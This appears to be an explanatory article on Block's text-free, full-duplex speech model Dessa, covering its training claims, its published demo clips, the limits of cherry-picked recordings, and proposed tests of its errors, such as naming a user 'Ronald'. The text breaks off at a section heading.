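# Dessa's published sample conversations and how users and the press received them in October 2026

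## What Block published on 23 October 2026

Dessa is an AI model that holds spoken conversations. Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, presented it on 23 October 2026 as a research preview, which consisted of a web page with six recordings, a waitlist, and early access for a few safety researchers. The voice in the recordings laughs, hesitates and talks over people much as a person would, and it drew wide attention. The public could not talk to Dessa, so almost everyone who formed an opinion of it based that opinion on conversations Block had chosen.

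A small lab inside Block built the model. Block's announcement page, *Dessa*, states that former members of a Toronto deep-learning startup, also called Dessa, founded the lab, and that it reports directly to Jack Dorsey, co-founder of Block and Twitter. Ragavan Thurairatnam leads the lab, with six other researchers and a handful of interns. The group's interest in lifelike speech dates back to at least 2019, when the startup made a synthetic imitation of the podcast host Joe Rogan.

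Dorsey made a more sweeping claim in a post on X, calling Dessa "the most authentic full-duplex speech model ever built" (quoted in Croucher, 2026, *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*). A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. There is no agreed measure of how authentic a speech model is, and Block did not propose one.

### The training claims

Block's boldest claim is that it trained Dessa from scratch on recorded human conversation, with no text and no pretrained models. A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of data, and developers usually start from one because it saves them most of the work. A typical voice assistant gets its grammar and general knowledge from a language model trained on an enormous amount of text. If Block's account is right, Dessa learned its grammar and anything it can say about films or marriages from recorded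 conversations alone.

Block believes this makes Dessa the first AI trained only on human speech that can hold a realistic live conversation, though it prefaces the claim with "as far as we know". The caution is sensible because an earlier system, Standard Intelligence's *hertz-dev*, was also a full-duplex, audio-only model. It had 8.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Standard Intelligence released it as a base model, which continues whatever sound it receives and has had no further training for a particular job. Whether it counts as a predecessor depends on what one means by "realistic".

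Several of Block's figures are hard to interpret. The company says it trained Dessa on only one NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 graphics processors. That is little hardware by the standards of the leading laboratories, but Block does not say how long the rack ran, and a year of running is about fifty times as much computation as a week. Block also says that Dessa learned language from "hundreds of times fewer words" than a large language model needs. The News International's *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) reported this as thousands of times fewer, perhaps confusing it with Block's statement that a spoken word takes up thousands of times more bytes than the same word typed. If, for example, Dessa heard 300 times fewer words and each took up 3,000 times more bytes, it would have taken in ten times as much raw data as the text model. Most of those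 bytes would carry the sound of a particular voice in a particular room, which is Block's point when it says that speech is harder to learn from than text.

Block says that Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip or better, without a connection to a data centre, and computes a second of speech in less than a second, as a live conversation requires. Running on a laptop suggests a fairly small model, but EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) noted that Block disclosed neither the model's size, nor the volume of training data, nor any evaluation results. *Block ukázal hlasovú AI Dessa trénovanú bez textu* (2026), published by the Slovak site SmartArena, pointed out that nobody outside the company knows which languages the training recordings contained or how Block checked their quality.

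Block gives three reasons for the project, which are curiosity, better understanding between people and machines, and safety. On safety, Block argues that AI systems are gaining power and independence but still detect almost no emotion in a speaker's voice, so a voice assistant might carry on as normal while the person talking to it is in serious pain. The premise is fair, since a transcript does lose such signals. However, this does not show that Dessa picks them up reliably or responds usefully when it does, and Block has published no measurements of either.

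### How a machine holds a conversation

Following one remark through different kinds of system helps show what Block was trying to improve on. Suppose someone says, "I was going to visit my brother on Friday, but", pauses for a second and a half, sighs, and adds, "he's back in hospital."

The older design is a cascade of three programs: a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. Before the language model can start, the system has to decide that the speaker has finished, usually by waiting for a fixed length of silence. If the limit is one second, the system treats the pause after "but" as the end. The language model receives half a sentence and writes a cheerful question about Friday, which the synthesiser starts to read out just as the speaker mentions the hospital. A two-second limit lets the whole sentence through,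 but makes every reply at least two seconds late. The sigh is lost in both cases, because an ordinary transcript doesn't record it.

Typed text also loses spoken stress, which can change what a sentence means. Block's example is "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code" (CUDA is NVIDIA's programming platform). Stressing "she" implies that the speaker suspects somebody else, while stressing "stole" implies that she may only have borrowed the code.

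Cascades are still used because they have advantages. The Decoder's *nvidia open sources personaplex* says that chaining programs together makes conversations robotic, with unnatural pauses, but also lets developers choose the voice and the role. Developers can also put the strongest available text model in the middle of the chain.

A speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. In principle, this preserves the sigh. The timing problem can remain, because such a model can still be turn-based, meaning that it waits until the other speaker has finished before answering. *one model talks another one thinks* describes ChatGPT's former Advanced Voice Mode as a single model that listened, reasoned and spoke in discrete turns. In response to the remark about the brother, a turn-based speech model might answer in a softer voice than a cascade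 would, but it would still have to make the same awkward choice about the pause.

A full-duplex model avoids the choice because it never has to decide that the speaker's turn is finished. It works in steps of a fraction of a second, and at each step it takes in the newest slice of the speaker's sound and puts out a slice of its own, which may be silence. While the speaker talks about Friday, the model outputs silence. During the pause it may stay silent or produce a quiet "mm-hm", which linguists call a backchannel, a sound that shows a listener is following. When the speaker says "hospital", the model can begin an "oh no" before the sentence is quite over, then fall silent again if the speaker carries on.

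Talking and listening at once also creates many more chances to go wrong. A murmur can land in the middle of a word, or a laugh can overlap the sigh. SmartArena observed that this ability does not make every interruption appropriate, and that a smooth rhythm can hide a factual mistake.

Full-duplex speech models existed before Dessa. NVIDIA credits Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai, with introducing the capability, and has its own full-duplex model, PersonaPlex. In April 2026 ByteDance's *introducing seed full duplex speech llm* (2026) announced another, Seeduplex, as the successor to a model that could not listen while speaking. GPT-Live-1, the ChatGPT voice in one of Block's clips, is also full-duplex.

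Unlike its rivals, Dessa uses no text, if Block's account holds. *PersonaPlex* (2026) describes speech and text as coupled in models of its type, and a user of PersonaPlex sets its role by writing a prompt. When a question needs more thought, GPT-Live passes it to a separate model, GPT-5.5, and keeps talking in the meantime. Block describes no such helper for Dessa, so its knowledge is likely to be thin, even if its manner of speaking is excellent.

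### The recordings

Each of the six clips on Block's page has two synchronised tracks, one for each speaker, so that a listener can follow where the voices overlap. Block added subtitles afterwards. The titles are Block's:

- **Talking about the release**: Dessa laughs in mid-sentence and gets louder on request.
- **Remembering a movie**: a person forgets the title of a film and Dessa supplies it.
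- **An anniversary surprise**: Dessa gasps, then gives thanks in what sounds like a tearful voice.
- **Expressive conversation**: the intonation and the speed of the speech vary widely.
- **Life advice**: Dessa responds to a person in a sympathetic tone.
- **Dessa in conversation with GPT-Live-1**: two synthetic voices talk to each other, with no human speaker.

Block promised more on X, where Thurairatnam posted them. Caffier (2026), in *Check Out the Many Uncanny, Human-ish Voices From Block's New AI Model*, described these:

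- **A guessing game**: a Block intern thinks of everyday objects and Dessa tries to name them.
- **A tired worker**: Dessa, in a different voice, complains of fatigue from a job picking produce.
- **Other short videos**: these show empathy and tearfulness, or set Dessa beside ChatGPT.

### Who could use it

Block wrote that it was "giving" a small group of AI safety researchers early access to look for risks it had not anticipated, and invited others in the field to get in touch. Everyone else could read the page and join a waitlist. Caffier reported that the researchers already had access, which goes slightly further than Block's wording. Four days after the announcement, InternetUA's *Жодного тексту* (2026), a Ukrainian report, still described limited access for safety specialists and a waiting list for everyone else. It added that the developers were preparing a large-scale launch, though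 Block's page gives no release date.

*Twitter founder's new talking bot nails human speech* (Laidlaw, 2026) was still discussing the demos on 4 November. As of early December, the press appears not to have reported wider access, a technical report, or published weights (the trained parameters, which anyone would need to run the model independently). Published weights would matter most because, if Dessa really does run on a laptop, thousands of people could check Block's recordings against their own conversations within a day.

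### What a chosen recording can show

Block calls every clip a live recording and adds, "Nobody steers it." If that is true, Dessa's half of the conversation was not scripted and no operator controlled it. Block does not say how many conversations were recorded, how many went badly, who chose the ones to publish and by what rule, or whether each clip is a whole conversation or the best minute of a long one. Croucher called the demos hand-picked, and SmartArena warned its readers that selected recordings are not an independent test.

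A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that only one conversation in ten goes well. The chance that a given attempt fails is then 0.9, and the chance that 30 attempts all fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.04. So the chance of at least one good clip is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

A model that produces a poor conversation nine times out of ten has a 96% chance of producing at least one good enough to publish in 30 tries. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody outside Block knows the real ones, and the calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

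Block published six clips on its page, and six good clips are not much harder to get than one. With the same poor model, 100 attempts give about a 94% chance of at least six successes, and 100 five-minute conversations take a little over eight hours. A far better model, one that does well nine times in ten, would almost certainly produce six good clips in ten attempts. The two companies could then publish equally appealing pages, and a visitor could hardly tell which model was which. It would help a great deal to know how many attempts each company made and how it chose its clips.

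Companies normally show their products at their best, and Block may have recorded eight conversations and published the six it liked. A genuine clip shows that Dessa did something once, which is already remarkable in some cases, but it gives almost no information about how often Dessa can do it. InternetUA generalized too far when it reported that during testing the model filled in film titles that people had forgotten. Block's page has one such clip, about one film, and reports no test.

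Several of the published clips contain errors. A company choosing its best material has every reason to leave out embarrassing mistakes, so these are probably errors that Block overlooked, thought harmless, or could not easily avoid. Such errors are unlikely to be rarer in the unpublished recordings. The clips are therefore better evidence of Dessa's weaknesses than of its strengths.

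## Laughing mid-sentence and the request about the microphone

In "Talking about the release", the first clip on Block's page, a person and Dessa discuss what is apparently Dessa's own release. Dessa laughs during the conversation and gets louder when asked. In the caption, Block compares this with rival systems: "Other models wait for you to finish, then laugh on cue."

"Mid-sentence" could mean that Dessa laughs during its own sentence or during the other person's. Block's remark about models that wait "for you to finish" suggests the other person's. The News International's *Jack Dorsey’s Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren’t happy* (2026) reported that Dessa can break into laughter mid-sentence, which sounds more like its own. The difference matters because an ordinary speech synthesiser can laugh in its own sentence if its script contains a laugh. Laughing at the right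 moment in someone else's sentence is harder, since the system has to follow that sentence as it is spoken. IT之家's *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, names ElevenLabs v4 and Fish Audio Drama 3 among the models that control emotion with tags, markers that set how a passage should sound. Block says Dessa's emotional expression is built in, but IT之家 thought it unclear whether some kind of tag still controls it underneath.

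Block's caption, "Ask it to speak up and it gets louder", paraphrases the request, and The News International's article repeats the point without quoting any dialogue. The exact wording would be useful to know. When a person leans towards a microphone, the listener hears a louder voice with less echo from the room. Dessa has no body to move, so if it got louder after being told to move closer to the microphone, it would have connected the instruction with its usual effect on the sound. That would be slightly more impressive than responding to a request to speak up, which states the desired effect.

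### How a laugh can start before the sentence ends

Block has not published Dessa's design. The designs of several other full-duplex models are public, and Dessa probably resembles them in outline.

In a typical design, an encoder turns each short slice of sound into codes, which are numbers that stand for kinds of sound. The model receives one stream of codes for the other speaker and another for its own voice. It uses everything in both streams so far to compute a probability for each code that could come next in its own stream, then picks one, usually with some randomness. A decoder turns that code back into sound. According to *PersonaPlex*, 2,048 of these steps cover 163.84 seconds of conversation, or 80 milliseconds each. The NVIDIA model it describes also has a third stream, for text.

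The model produces laughter by the same procedure as speech, drawing on a single set of codes that covers the first breath of a laugh, the word "yes" and silence. While someone describes a dull meeting, the model might give silence a probability of 97% and the start of a laugh 0.1%. After a funny joke, the probability of a laugh might jump to 30%, because people in the training recordings often laughed after similar sounds. Once the model's own stream contains the first fragment of a laugh, more laughter becomes the most likely continuation, and a one-second laugh takes 12 or 13 steps.

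The "similar sounds" need not be the words of the joke. People telling jokes often sound amused, and sometimes they laugh first, so a model could learn to laugh along with an amused voice without following the joke. The clip doesn't show which Dessa does. A simple experiment would be to tell Dessa a good joke in a flat voice, then read it a bus timetable while barely holding back laughter. If it laughs only at the timetable, it is responding to tone.

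A timing example shows why listening and speaking at once matters so much here. Suppose that a joke lands 2.0 seconds into a recording and the speaker carries on until 4.5 seconds. A turn-based system might wait for half a second of silence. It cannot laugh before

4.5 + 0.5 = 5.0 seconds.

If the laugh comes three seconds after the joke, the speaker has said another five to eight words, at two or three words a second, and may have moved on to something sad. A full-duplex model with 80-millisecond steps takes in the sound from 2.00 to 2.08 seconds and can start a laugh in its next step, at about 2.1 seconds.

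A faster computer would not close this gap. Even with no waiting time, the turn-based system could not laugh before 4.5 seconds, because it has to follow the rule about taking turns. A cascade can drop that rule too. *DuplexCascade* (2026) describes one that uses very short turns instead of a silence detector. Such a system could in principle laugh in time, but only at jokes that still work as text.

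The 2.1-second figure is the earliest a laugh could start, and a good laugh may well come later. People need a moment to get a joke, and a model that learned from their recordings would tend to pick up their delay. Speed is also easy to achieve if it is the only thing measured. SmartArena argued that it matters whether a system stays silent while a person is still thinking, as well as how soon it starts to answer. For laughter, the equivalent would be to count the laughs that come in the wrong place, such as halfway through bad news.

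### An earlier model that learned to laugh without text

Block's comparison with "other models" is fair to turn-based assistants, but in 2022 a text-free model already produced laughter on one speaker's channel while speech continued on the other's. *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) introduced dGSLM, which the researchers described as the first "textless" model able to generate natural-sounding spoken dialogue. The team, most of whom worked at Meta, trained it on 2,000 hours of telephone calls from the Fisher collection, which keeps the two speakers on separate channels. They used no transcripts or labels, so nobody marked where people laughed.

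*SLIDE* (2025), which describes a later system, lists dGSLM's three parts: an encoder that turns speech into units, a language model that predicts the next units, and a decoder that turns units back into speech. The language model has two "towers", one for each speaker. Each tower can use what the other is processing, so a laugh on one channel can depend on what is on the other channel at that moment. Nguyen and colleagues reported that dGSLM generated speech and laughter on both channels simultaneously, with more natural turn-taking than a text-based cascade.

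The dGSLM model laughed a little less than people do. In *Towards human-like spoken dialogue generation between AI agents from written dialogue* (2023), an automatic detector found 1,268 laughs in real conversations and 998 in dGSLM's, or about 79% as many. dGSLM's laughter lasted about 82% as long in total. These are respectable numbers for a model trained only on telephone calls, but a count is a poor measure of timing. The detector also found 1,011 laughs in the output of a simpler system that could not laugh while listening, because the scripts it read aloud often contained laughter.

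dGSLM also produced backchannels. In the benchmark results that *PersonaPlex* reports, it produced them more often than Moshi, the later French model, and less often than PersonaPlex.

dGSLM's main weakness was incoherence. When a user interrupted with a question, an AI grader gave its answers an average score of 0.2, compared with 4.2 for PersonaPlex's. *SLIDE* also identifies incoherent content as dGSLM's main difficulty, and addresses it by reintroducing text. A large language model writes the conversation, and a two-tower model works out the timing.

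Most of the better-known successors also used text in some form. *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026) traces the development from dGSLM to systems like Moshi, which can take a live person's speech on one channel while answering on the other. In between came two research models, LSLM and NTPP, which let the two streams influence each other in richer ways. According to the paper, two-channel recordings are so scarce that many of these models have a believable rhythm but produce nonsense. NVIDIA's team got round the shortage by using large amounts of synthetic speech, and its model, PersonaPlex, produces coherent speech but few backchannels. Research without text also continued, for example in *Real-Time Textless Dialogue Generation* (2025).

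Given this background, the laugh is the less surprising part of Block's clip. But dGSLM could not talk sensibly for long, so if Dessa does so without any text, that is a considerable advance.

The quantity of data may explain much of it. Block says that Dessa needed hundreds of times fewer words than a large language model. Suppose the language model had ten trillion words and Dessa had 300 times fewer, about 33 billion. An hour of conversation holds roughly 10,000 words, so Dessa's training data would have come to over three million hours, more than a thousand times as much as dGSLM's. Much more cautious assumptions, one trillion words and 900 times fewer, still give about 110,000 hours, or 55 times as much. These are guesses based on a vague figure, but they suggest that Block had far more recorded conversation than the researchers of 2022.

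### "Nobody taught it that"

Block ends its caption with "Nobody taught it that." The sentence comes straight after the one about volume, though a reader could take it to cover the laughter as well. It could mean that Block never trained Dessa specifically for the behaviour, for example by collecting examples of requests to speak up or by rewarding the model for obeying them. It could also be a much bigger claim, that the training recordings contained no such behaviour and Dessa came up with it unaided.

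The modest claim is believable. dGSLM learned to laugh without anyone labelling a laugh, and recordings also carry differences in loudness unless the developers even out the volume beforehand. Only Block knows whether it gave Dessa any extra training, but Dessa could have behaved as it does in the clip without it.

The bigger claim is almost certainly false for laughter, which is common in ordinary conversation, and probably false for volume too. The Fisher calls used for PersonaPlex average ten minutes, and at that length dGSLM's 2,000 hours would be about 12,000 calls. If only one call in a hundred included a request to speak up, dGSLM's training data would include 120 examples, most of them presumably followed by a louder voice. A collection the size of Block's might contain many thousands. Block itself says elsewhere on the page that Dessa learned when to interject from real conversation,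 which would mean that the people in the recordings taught it.

Developers also teach a model by choosing what to include in its training. The system in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) speaks from text that runs slightly ahead of its voice. During training, its developers do not score it on wordless vocal sounds before the first transcribed word, so that it does not learn to make sounds without text. That rule would cover a chuckle before the first word.

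NVIDIA, by contrast, added 1,217 hours of real Fisher calls to the training data for the public version of PersonaPlex, to improve its emotional responses and backchannels such as "mm-hm". The measured frequency of backchannels rose from 0.025 to 0.042, an increase of about two-thirds. The new recordings may not account for the whole increase, because NVIDIA also changed the synthetic voices and the program that generated the synthetic speech.

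In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) deliberately taught models to backchannel by attaching a small component to PersonaPlex and to a smaller model, F-Actor. The component reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes at each step, and estimates whether a backchannel should begin. When the estimate passes an adjustable threshold, the system makes the model produce one. Backchannels became more frequent and better timed, and human raters judged them to be on a par with real ones.

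This result also lends Block some support. The team found that the hidden states already predicted when real people would respond, before the new component processed them. General training on conversation had evidently taught the models something about timing that they seldom used. Dessa may well have learned its response to "speak up" in the same incidental way.

### Testing the volume change

A cascade would not normally have produced the louder reply. Its language model would receive the words "speak up" and write something like an apology, which a synthesiser would read at the same volume as before unless a developer had built in a volume control. The request seems to have changed the sound of Dessa's reply as well as the words.

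One success can't establish that Dessa got louder because of the request. Dessa's voice varies a good deal anyway, and Block advertises that range in another clip. The reply may have been louder only because it happened to be livelier than the one before. The clip also doesn't show how often Dessa gets louder on request, how large the change usually is, or whether it lasts a minute.

Repeated trials would answer these questions and take little effort. A tester could hold the same short conversation 40 times, asking Dessa to speak up in 20 of them and making a neutral remark of about the same length in the other 20. Comparing Dessa's loudness before and after would show whether the request makes the difference. The tester should also ask Dessa to speak more quietly in some further trials, because a model that becomes more animated whenever someone comments on its voice would get louder then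 too. Other trials could vary the wording, from "speak up" to "move closer to the microphone" to "you're very faint", to test whether Dessa responds to the meaning or to one familiar phrase.

Twenty successes in 20 attempts would be strong evidence. A model that obeyed only half the time would do that about once in a million tries, and one that obeyed 86% of the time would do it about once in 20. A single success is much weaker evidence, because a model that obeys half the time has an even chance of producing one. At half a minute each, the 40 conversations would take 20 minutes, and the safety researchers with early access could run them and the variations in an afternoon.

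## Calling Dheer "Ronald", the guessing game and the forgotten title

A model can laugh at the right moment or raise its voice without understanding much of what the other person means. Other exchanges, including two apparent failures and one success, give a better idea of Dessa's comprehension, its knowledge and how well it keeps track of a conversation.

### The wrong name

Dessa reportedly called a man named Dheer "Ronald". Block does not mention the mistake in its captions, and neither does Caffier in describing the clips. It is unclear whether Dheer had given his name during the conversation and, if so, how long before the mistake, or whether he corrected Dessa afterwards.

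If Dheer never said his name, Dessa invented one, as a model might when it continues a conversation the way recorded conversations usually go. If he did say it, Dessa may have misheard him, or heard him correctly but lost the name by the time it needed it. It may also have kept some trace of the name and still produced "Ronald", because its training recordings probably contain far more Ronalds than Dheers.

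Simple mishearing seems the least likely of these. "Dheer" is an Indian name of one syllable that sounds much like "deer", so a mishearing would more likely produce "dear", "Keir" or "Pierre". "Ronald" has two syllables, different vowels and a different first consonant. The names share an R and a D, but in the opposite order. This is an inference from the names alone, and a cough or a bad microphone could have hidden the name.

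The fact that Ronald is a more common name would also be unlikely to cause this error by itself. Suppose the training recordings contain 10,000 Ronalds for every Dheer. A listener who considers both the sound and how common each name is should still choose Dheer if someone saying "Dheer" is more than 10,000 times as likely to produce that sound as someone saying "Ronald". On a clear recording this would be true, since hardly anyone pronounces "Ronald" as one syllable rhyming with "deer". Ronald would be the better guess only if most of the information in the sound had been lost.

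My best guess is therefore a mixture, in which Dessa lost the name and replaced it with a plausible one. Michael or James would have been more likely choices, but these models usually pick with some randomness, and Ronald was among the most popular American boys' names of the 1940s.

A model of this type can easily lose a name because it can use only the stretch of conversation that it keeps available. NVIDIA trained PersonaPlex on stretches of less than three minutes. Block has not published Dessa's limit, but if it is similar, a name given in the first ten seconds would no longer be available by the fifth minute. Even within the limit, the model could lose "Dheer" because the name is so short. It lasts perhaps four-tenths of a second, which at 80 milliseconds per step is five of the 3,750 steps in a five-minute conversation.

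A cascade has an advantage here because once the speech recogniser has written "Dheer", the letters stay in the transcript and the language model can copy them. But the recogniser has to get the name right first, and recognisers are known to struggle with unusual names. In *"Sorry, I Didn't Catch That"*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) ran recordings of people saying American street names through 15 speech recognition models. On average, the models got roughly four in ten names wrong. Further training on fewer than 1,000 synthetic examples with varied pronunciations helped considerably, which suggests the models' original training data had too few unusual names.

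Developers can also give many speech recognisers a written list of names to expect, and a PersonaPlex user could put the name in its written prompt. According to Block, Dessa takes in only sound, so someone would have to say the name aloud, and the model might not retain it.

Errors like calling Dheer "Ronald" could matter commercially. IT之家 noted that Square already uses voice AI to handle orders, and suggested that a model running on local devices could let Block offer merchants more voice products at lower cost. If a café called out "Ronald" when Dheer's coffee was ready, it would cause a little confusion, but a similar error in a delivery address would be worse.

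A fairly short experiment could separate the possible causes. A tester would choose 12 common names and 12 rare ones of similar length, introduce himself or herself to Dessa by one of them, and ask for it back. The tester would do this at once in one conversation, after a minute of talk about something else in another, and after five minutes in a third. That makes 72 conversations and about two and a half hours of talking. Each cause should leave a different pattern of errors:

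| Cause | Asked at once | Asked after five minutes | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | Often wrong | Wrong about as often | A name that sounds similar |
| Forgetting | Usually right | Often wrong, for common and rare names alike | Any name, or none |
| Pull of common names | Wrong mainly for rare names | Wrong mainly for rare names | A common name |

A mixture of causes would make these patterns harder to tell apart. To help separate them, a tester could ask, "Is my name Ronald or Dheer?" If Dessa reliably chose Dheer, it would have kept the name and failed only to produce it. The tester would need to vary the order of the two names, because a model that had retained nothing might repeat whichever name came last.

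### The guessing game

Caffier reported that in the guessing game, Dessa's first guess at the object a Block intern was thinking of was right twice in a row, but Dessa then kept guessing after being told it had won.

How impressive the correct guesses are depends on the clues. Neither Caffier's nor The News International's account of the game mentions what the intern said beforehand. If she gave a clue such as "you drink coffee out of it", Dessa needed only an ordinary vocabulary and the ability to connect a description with an object. That would still be real, if modest, understanding, and more than the text-free models of 2022 could reliably show.

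If there were no clues, luck would have to explain most of it. People who think of an everyday object tend to choose from a short list, so suppose that Dessa's favourite guess is right one time in ten. It would then be right twice in a row one time in 100. If Block recorded 100 such pairs of rounds, the chance of at least one double success would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Nobody outside Block knows how many games the team played. An intern who had played often might also have learned which objects Dessa tends to guess, and picked one of them without meaning to help it.

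The extra guessing is more revealing. Caffier took it as a typical limitation of AI comprehension, which is probably right but incomplete, because the guessing could have several causes.

The training recordings may encourage it. In most guessing games the first guess is wrong and the player tries again. If that happens 95 times in 100, a model that learns how conversations usually continue will learn that one guess is usually followed by another. To stop guessing, the model has to give the intern's reply enough weight to override that pattern, and the reply may be only a word or two long.

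The wording of the reply could make things worse. Block gives "yeah!" and "got it!" as examples of the backchannels that Dessa learned from real conversation, where a listener who murmurs "got it" is usually encouraging the speaker to go on. If the intern said something like "yeah, you got it!", Dessa may have taken the confirmation as encouragement to continue. A person tells the two meanings apart by remembering that a game is in progress. This explanation is conjecture, since the press reports do not give the intern's exact words.

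Timing might account for one extra guess, because a full-duplex model can start its next guess while the other player is still announcing the result. The model might also have responded as if a new round had begun. Neither possibility explains a long run of guesses well, and Caffier does not say how many there were.

A tester could play 30 rounds, ending ten with "yes", ten with "you got it", and ten with "you've won, the game is over, let's talk about lunch". If Dessa stopped guessing only after the last of these, it would be following the game but missing short signals. If it kept guessing even then, it would have lost track of what the conversation was about.

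SmartArena argued that anyone judging a voice system should check whether it remembers earlier parts of the conversation and gives relevant answers. The game is a small test of both. The general design of speech models doesn't prevent them from passing it. Text models also have to work out from the conversation that a game has ended, and good ones do so easily. Dessa probably differs from them in how much it has learned about meaning.

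### The forgotten film title

Dessa did better in "Remembering a movie", where it finished the sentence of someone who had forgotten a film's title. Block writes in the caption that Dessa "knows a surprising amount, considering every fact it has come from raw sound."

A model of this type is trained to predict the sounds that come next, which is close to completing someone's sentence. People often forget film titles and friends supply them, so the recordings would include many examples. A question such as "Who directed the film, and in what year?" would be harder, because people say such things less often.

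The film's fame also matters, though Block does not mention it in the caption. Suppose people bring up a particular film once in every 10,000 hours of conversation. It would probably not come up at all in the 2,000 hours of telephone calls used to train dGSLM, the text-free model from 2022. In three million hours, one of the rough estimates above for Dessa, it would come up about 300 times. Even in 110,000 hours, the much more cautious estimate, it would come up 11 times. A model with as much data as Block's could therefore learn well-known titles without anyone deliberately teaching them.

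The same arithmetic helps to explain how a model could identify a film but get a name wrong. If the name Dheer came up once every million hours, three million hours would contain three mentions. Dessa could in principle repeat a name it had never heard before, as people do, but it would have to copy the sound from the conversation instead of falling back on a familiar name.

The Japanese news site Gigazine reported an exchange about the *Zelda* video games in which Dessa offered the title "Majora's Mask". This is probably separate from the film exchange, since *Majora's Mask* is a game and Block's caption refers to a movie, but both could come from the same recording. The title is slightly harder to know than the name of a blockbuster, though the game has sold millions of copies and its fans discuss it often.

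Knowledge picked up from conversation is likely to be uneven. People often talk about films, food and their relatives, but rarely mention the boiling point of ethanol. They also repeat mistakes, such as quoting Darth Vader as saying "Luke, I am your father", when the line in the film is "No, I am your father". A model trained only on conversation could easily learn the misquote. Written sources include the film's script as well as the misquote.

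SmartArena pointed out that Block has not disclosed how Dessa performs on questions that require precise facts. A useful test would give Dessa descriptions of 100 real films, from the very famous to the obscure, and 10 invented ones, all without their titles. If Dessa named 80 of the real films and gave no title for the invented ones, that would show considerable knowledge of film. If it confidently gave a title for all 110, the fluent completion in Block's clip would be less reassuring, because someone who has forgotten a title would have trouble noticing a wrong one.

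### Why meaning is hard to learn from sound

Most voice models avoid this problem by getting their knowledge from text, as IT之家 noted. NVIDIA credits PersonaPlex's understanding of meaning to Helium, its underlying language model. Moshi also starts from a text model, and it predicts each word as text shortly before producing the sound, which makes its language considerably better. If Block's account is accurate, Dessa has no such help from text.

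One difficulty is length. A text model reads a 1,000-word story as about 1,300 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading the story aloud at 2.5 words a second takes 400 seconds. At 80 milliseconds a step, a speech model needs 5,000 steps to cover that time, and designs like Moshi's use eight codes for each step, or 40,000 in all. The speech model therefore has to connect the end of the story with the beginning across a much longer sequence.

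Another difficulty is that most of what a speech model has to predict has nothing to do with meaning. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose its uncertainty about the next spoken word is 100 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Eight bits concern which word it will be, and the other 92 concern pitch, breath, accent and background noise. If the model gets much better at meaning and cuts the eight bits to six, its total uncertainty falls by only 2%, while the same improvement would cut a text model's uncertainty by a quarter. Training rewards any reduction in the total, so a speech model can make progress for a long time by getting better at predicting voices and background noise.

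The early system dGSLM used telephone calls from a 2004 collection, and The Decoder reported that its team expected higher-quality data to produce better audio. The team also regarded learning directly from sound as an essential part of future AI systems.

In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) measured how much speech-only models still had to improve. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and tested their grammar and their understanding of short stories. In a typical story test, the model hears two versions of a story with different endings and passes if it gives the sensible ending a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

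Encouragingly, the models improved predictably with more computation, but their language ability improved up to 1,000 times more slowly than that of text models. Cuervo and Marxer also tried adding simple synthetic spoken stories to improve how well the models handled meaning, so the content of the recordings may matter as well as the quantity.

Later work found a faster method, but it relies on text. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) studied models that start from a trained text model and then learn from a mixture of speech and writing, in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*. These models used additional computation much more efficiently than speech-only models. This is encouraging for voice assistants in general, but it does not explain how Dessa could have succeeded without text.

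Block's claim to have used hundreds of times fewer words than a large language model and the 2024 result can both be true, because they measure different things. Cuervo and Marxer asked how much computation a speech model needs to reach a given level of ability. Block compares the number of words Dessa heard with the number read by models that can do far more. Block partly concedes this difference in ability when it jokes that language models also have to learn the programming language C++.

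OpenAI's GPT-2, an older text model released in 2019, is a fairer comparison. It wrote fluent English after training on 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly seven billion words. The assumptions that gave three million hours of recordings imply that Dessa was trained on about 33 billion words, nearly five times as many. The more cautious assumptions imply about 1.1 billion, which would be impressively few. Block's "hundreds of times fewer" is compatible with both figures, so it does not establish that Dessa learns efficiently.

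If Block's rack of 72 processors ran at 40% of its rated speed for a month, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, around 60% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Dividing that by 1,000, the worst figure from 2024, leaves about 1.9 × 10^20. This applies the 2024 result crudely, and Block may have found better methods or run the rack for much longer. The estimate would put Dessa's command of language somewhere between OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018 and GPT-2. Models of that period wrote grammatical sentences and had learned many famous titles, but they often lost track of the subject.

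The exchanges described here fit that picture reasonably well, but a stronger model could occasionally make the same mistakes, so they are weak evidence of Dessa's exact level. They do suggest that reviewers who called Dessa unintelligent had some grounds, and that Block did not need to overturn the earlier scaling results to produce a model that sounds this good.

SmartArena concluded that nobody outside Block can yet judge whether learning from speech alone is more efficient than the usual methods. Block's own list of questions for researchers includes how efficiently such models learn language and facts compared with text models. The most direct test would be to transcribe Dessa's training recordings, train a text model of the same size on the transcripts, and ask both models the same questions. Because both would have been trained on the same conversations, any difference in their answers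 about films would be much easier to interpret.

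## Tearful thanks, life advice and an invented working life

Block writes that Dessa "natively hears and speaks emotion". Those are separate abilities, and a good conversational voice needs both, as well as the ability to respond suitably to the other speaker's emotion. Sesame, which builds spoken companions, divides the task in a similar way in *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*. It lists reading and responding to emotion separately from adjusting one's tone to the situation, and admits that its own voices are "not there yet".

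Block's emotional clips are good evidence that Dessa can produce emotion. They are much weaker evidence that it can hear it.

### What the emotional clips show

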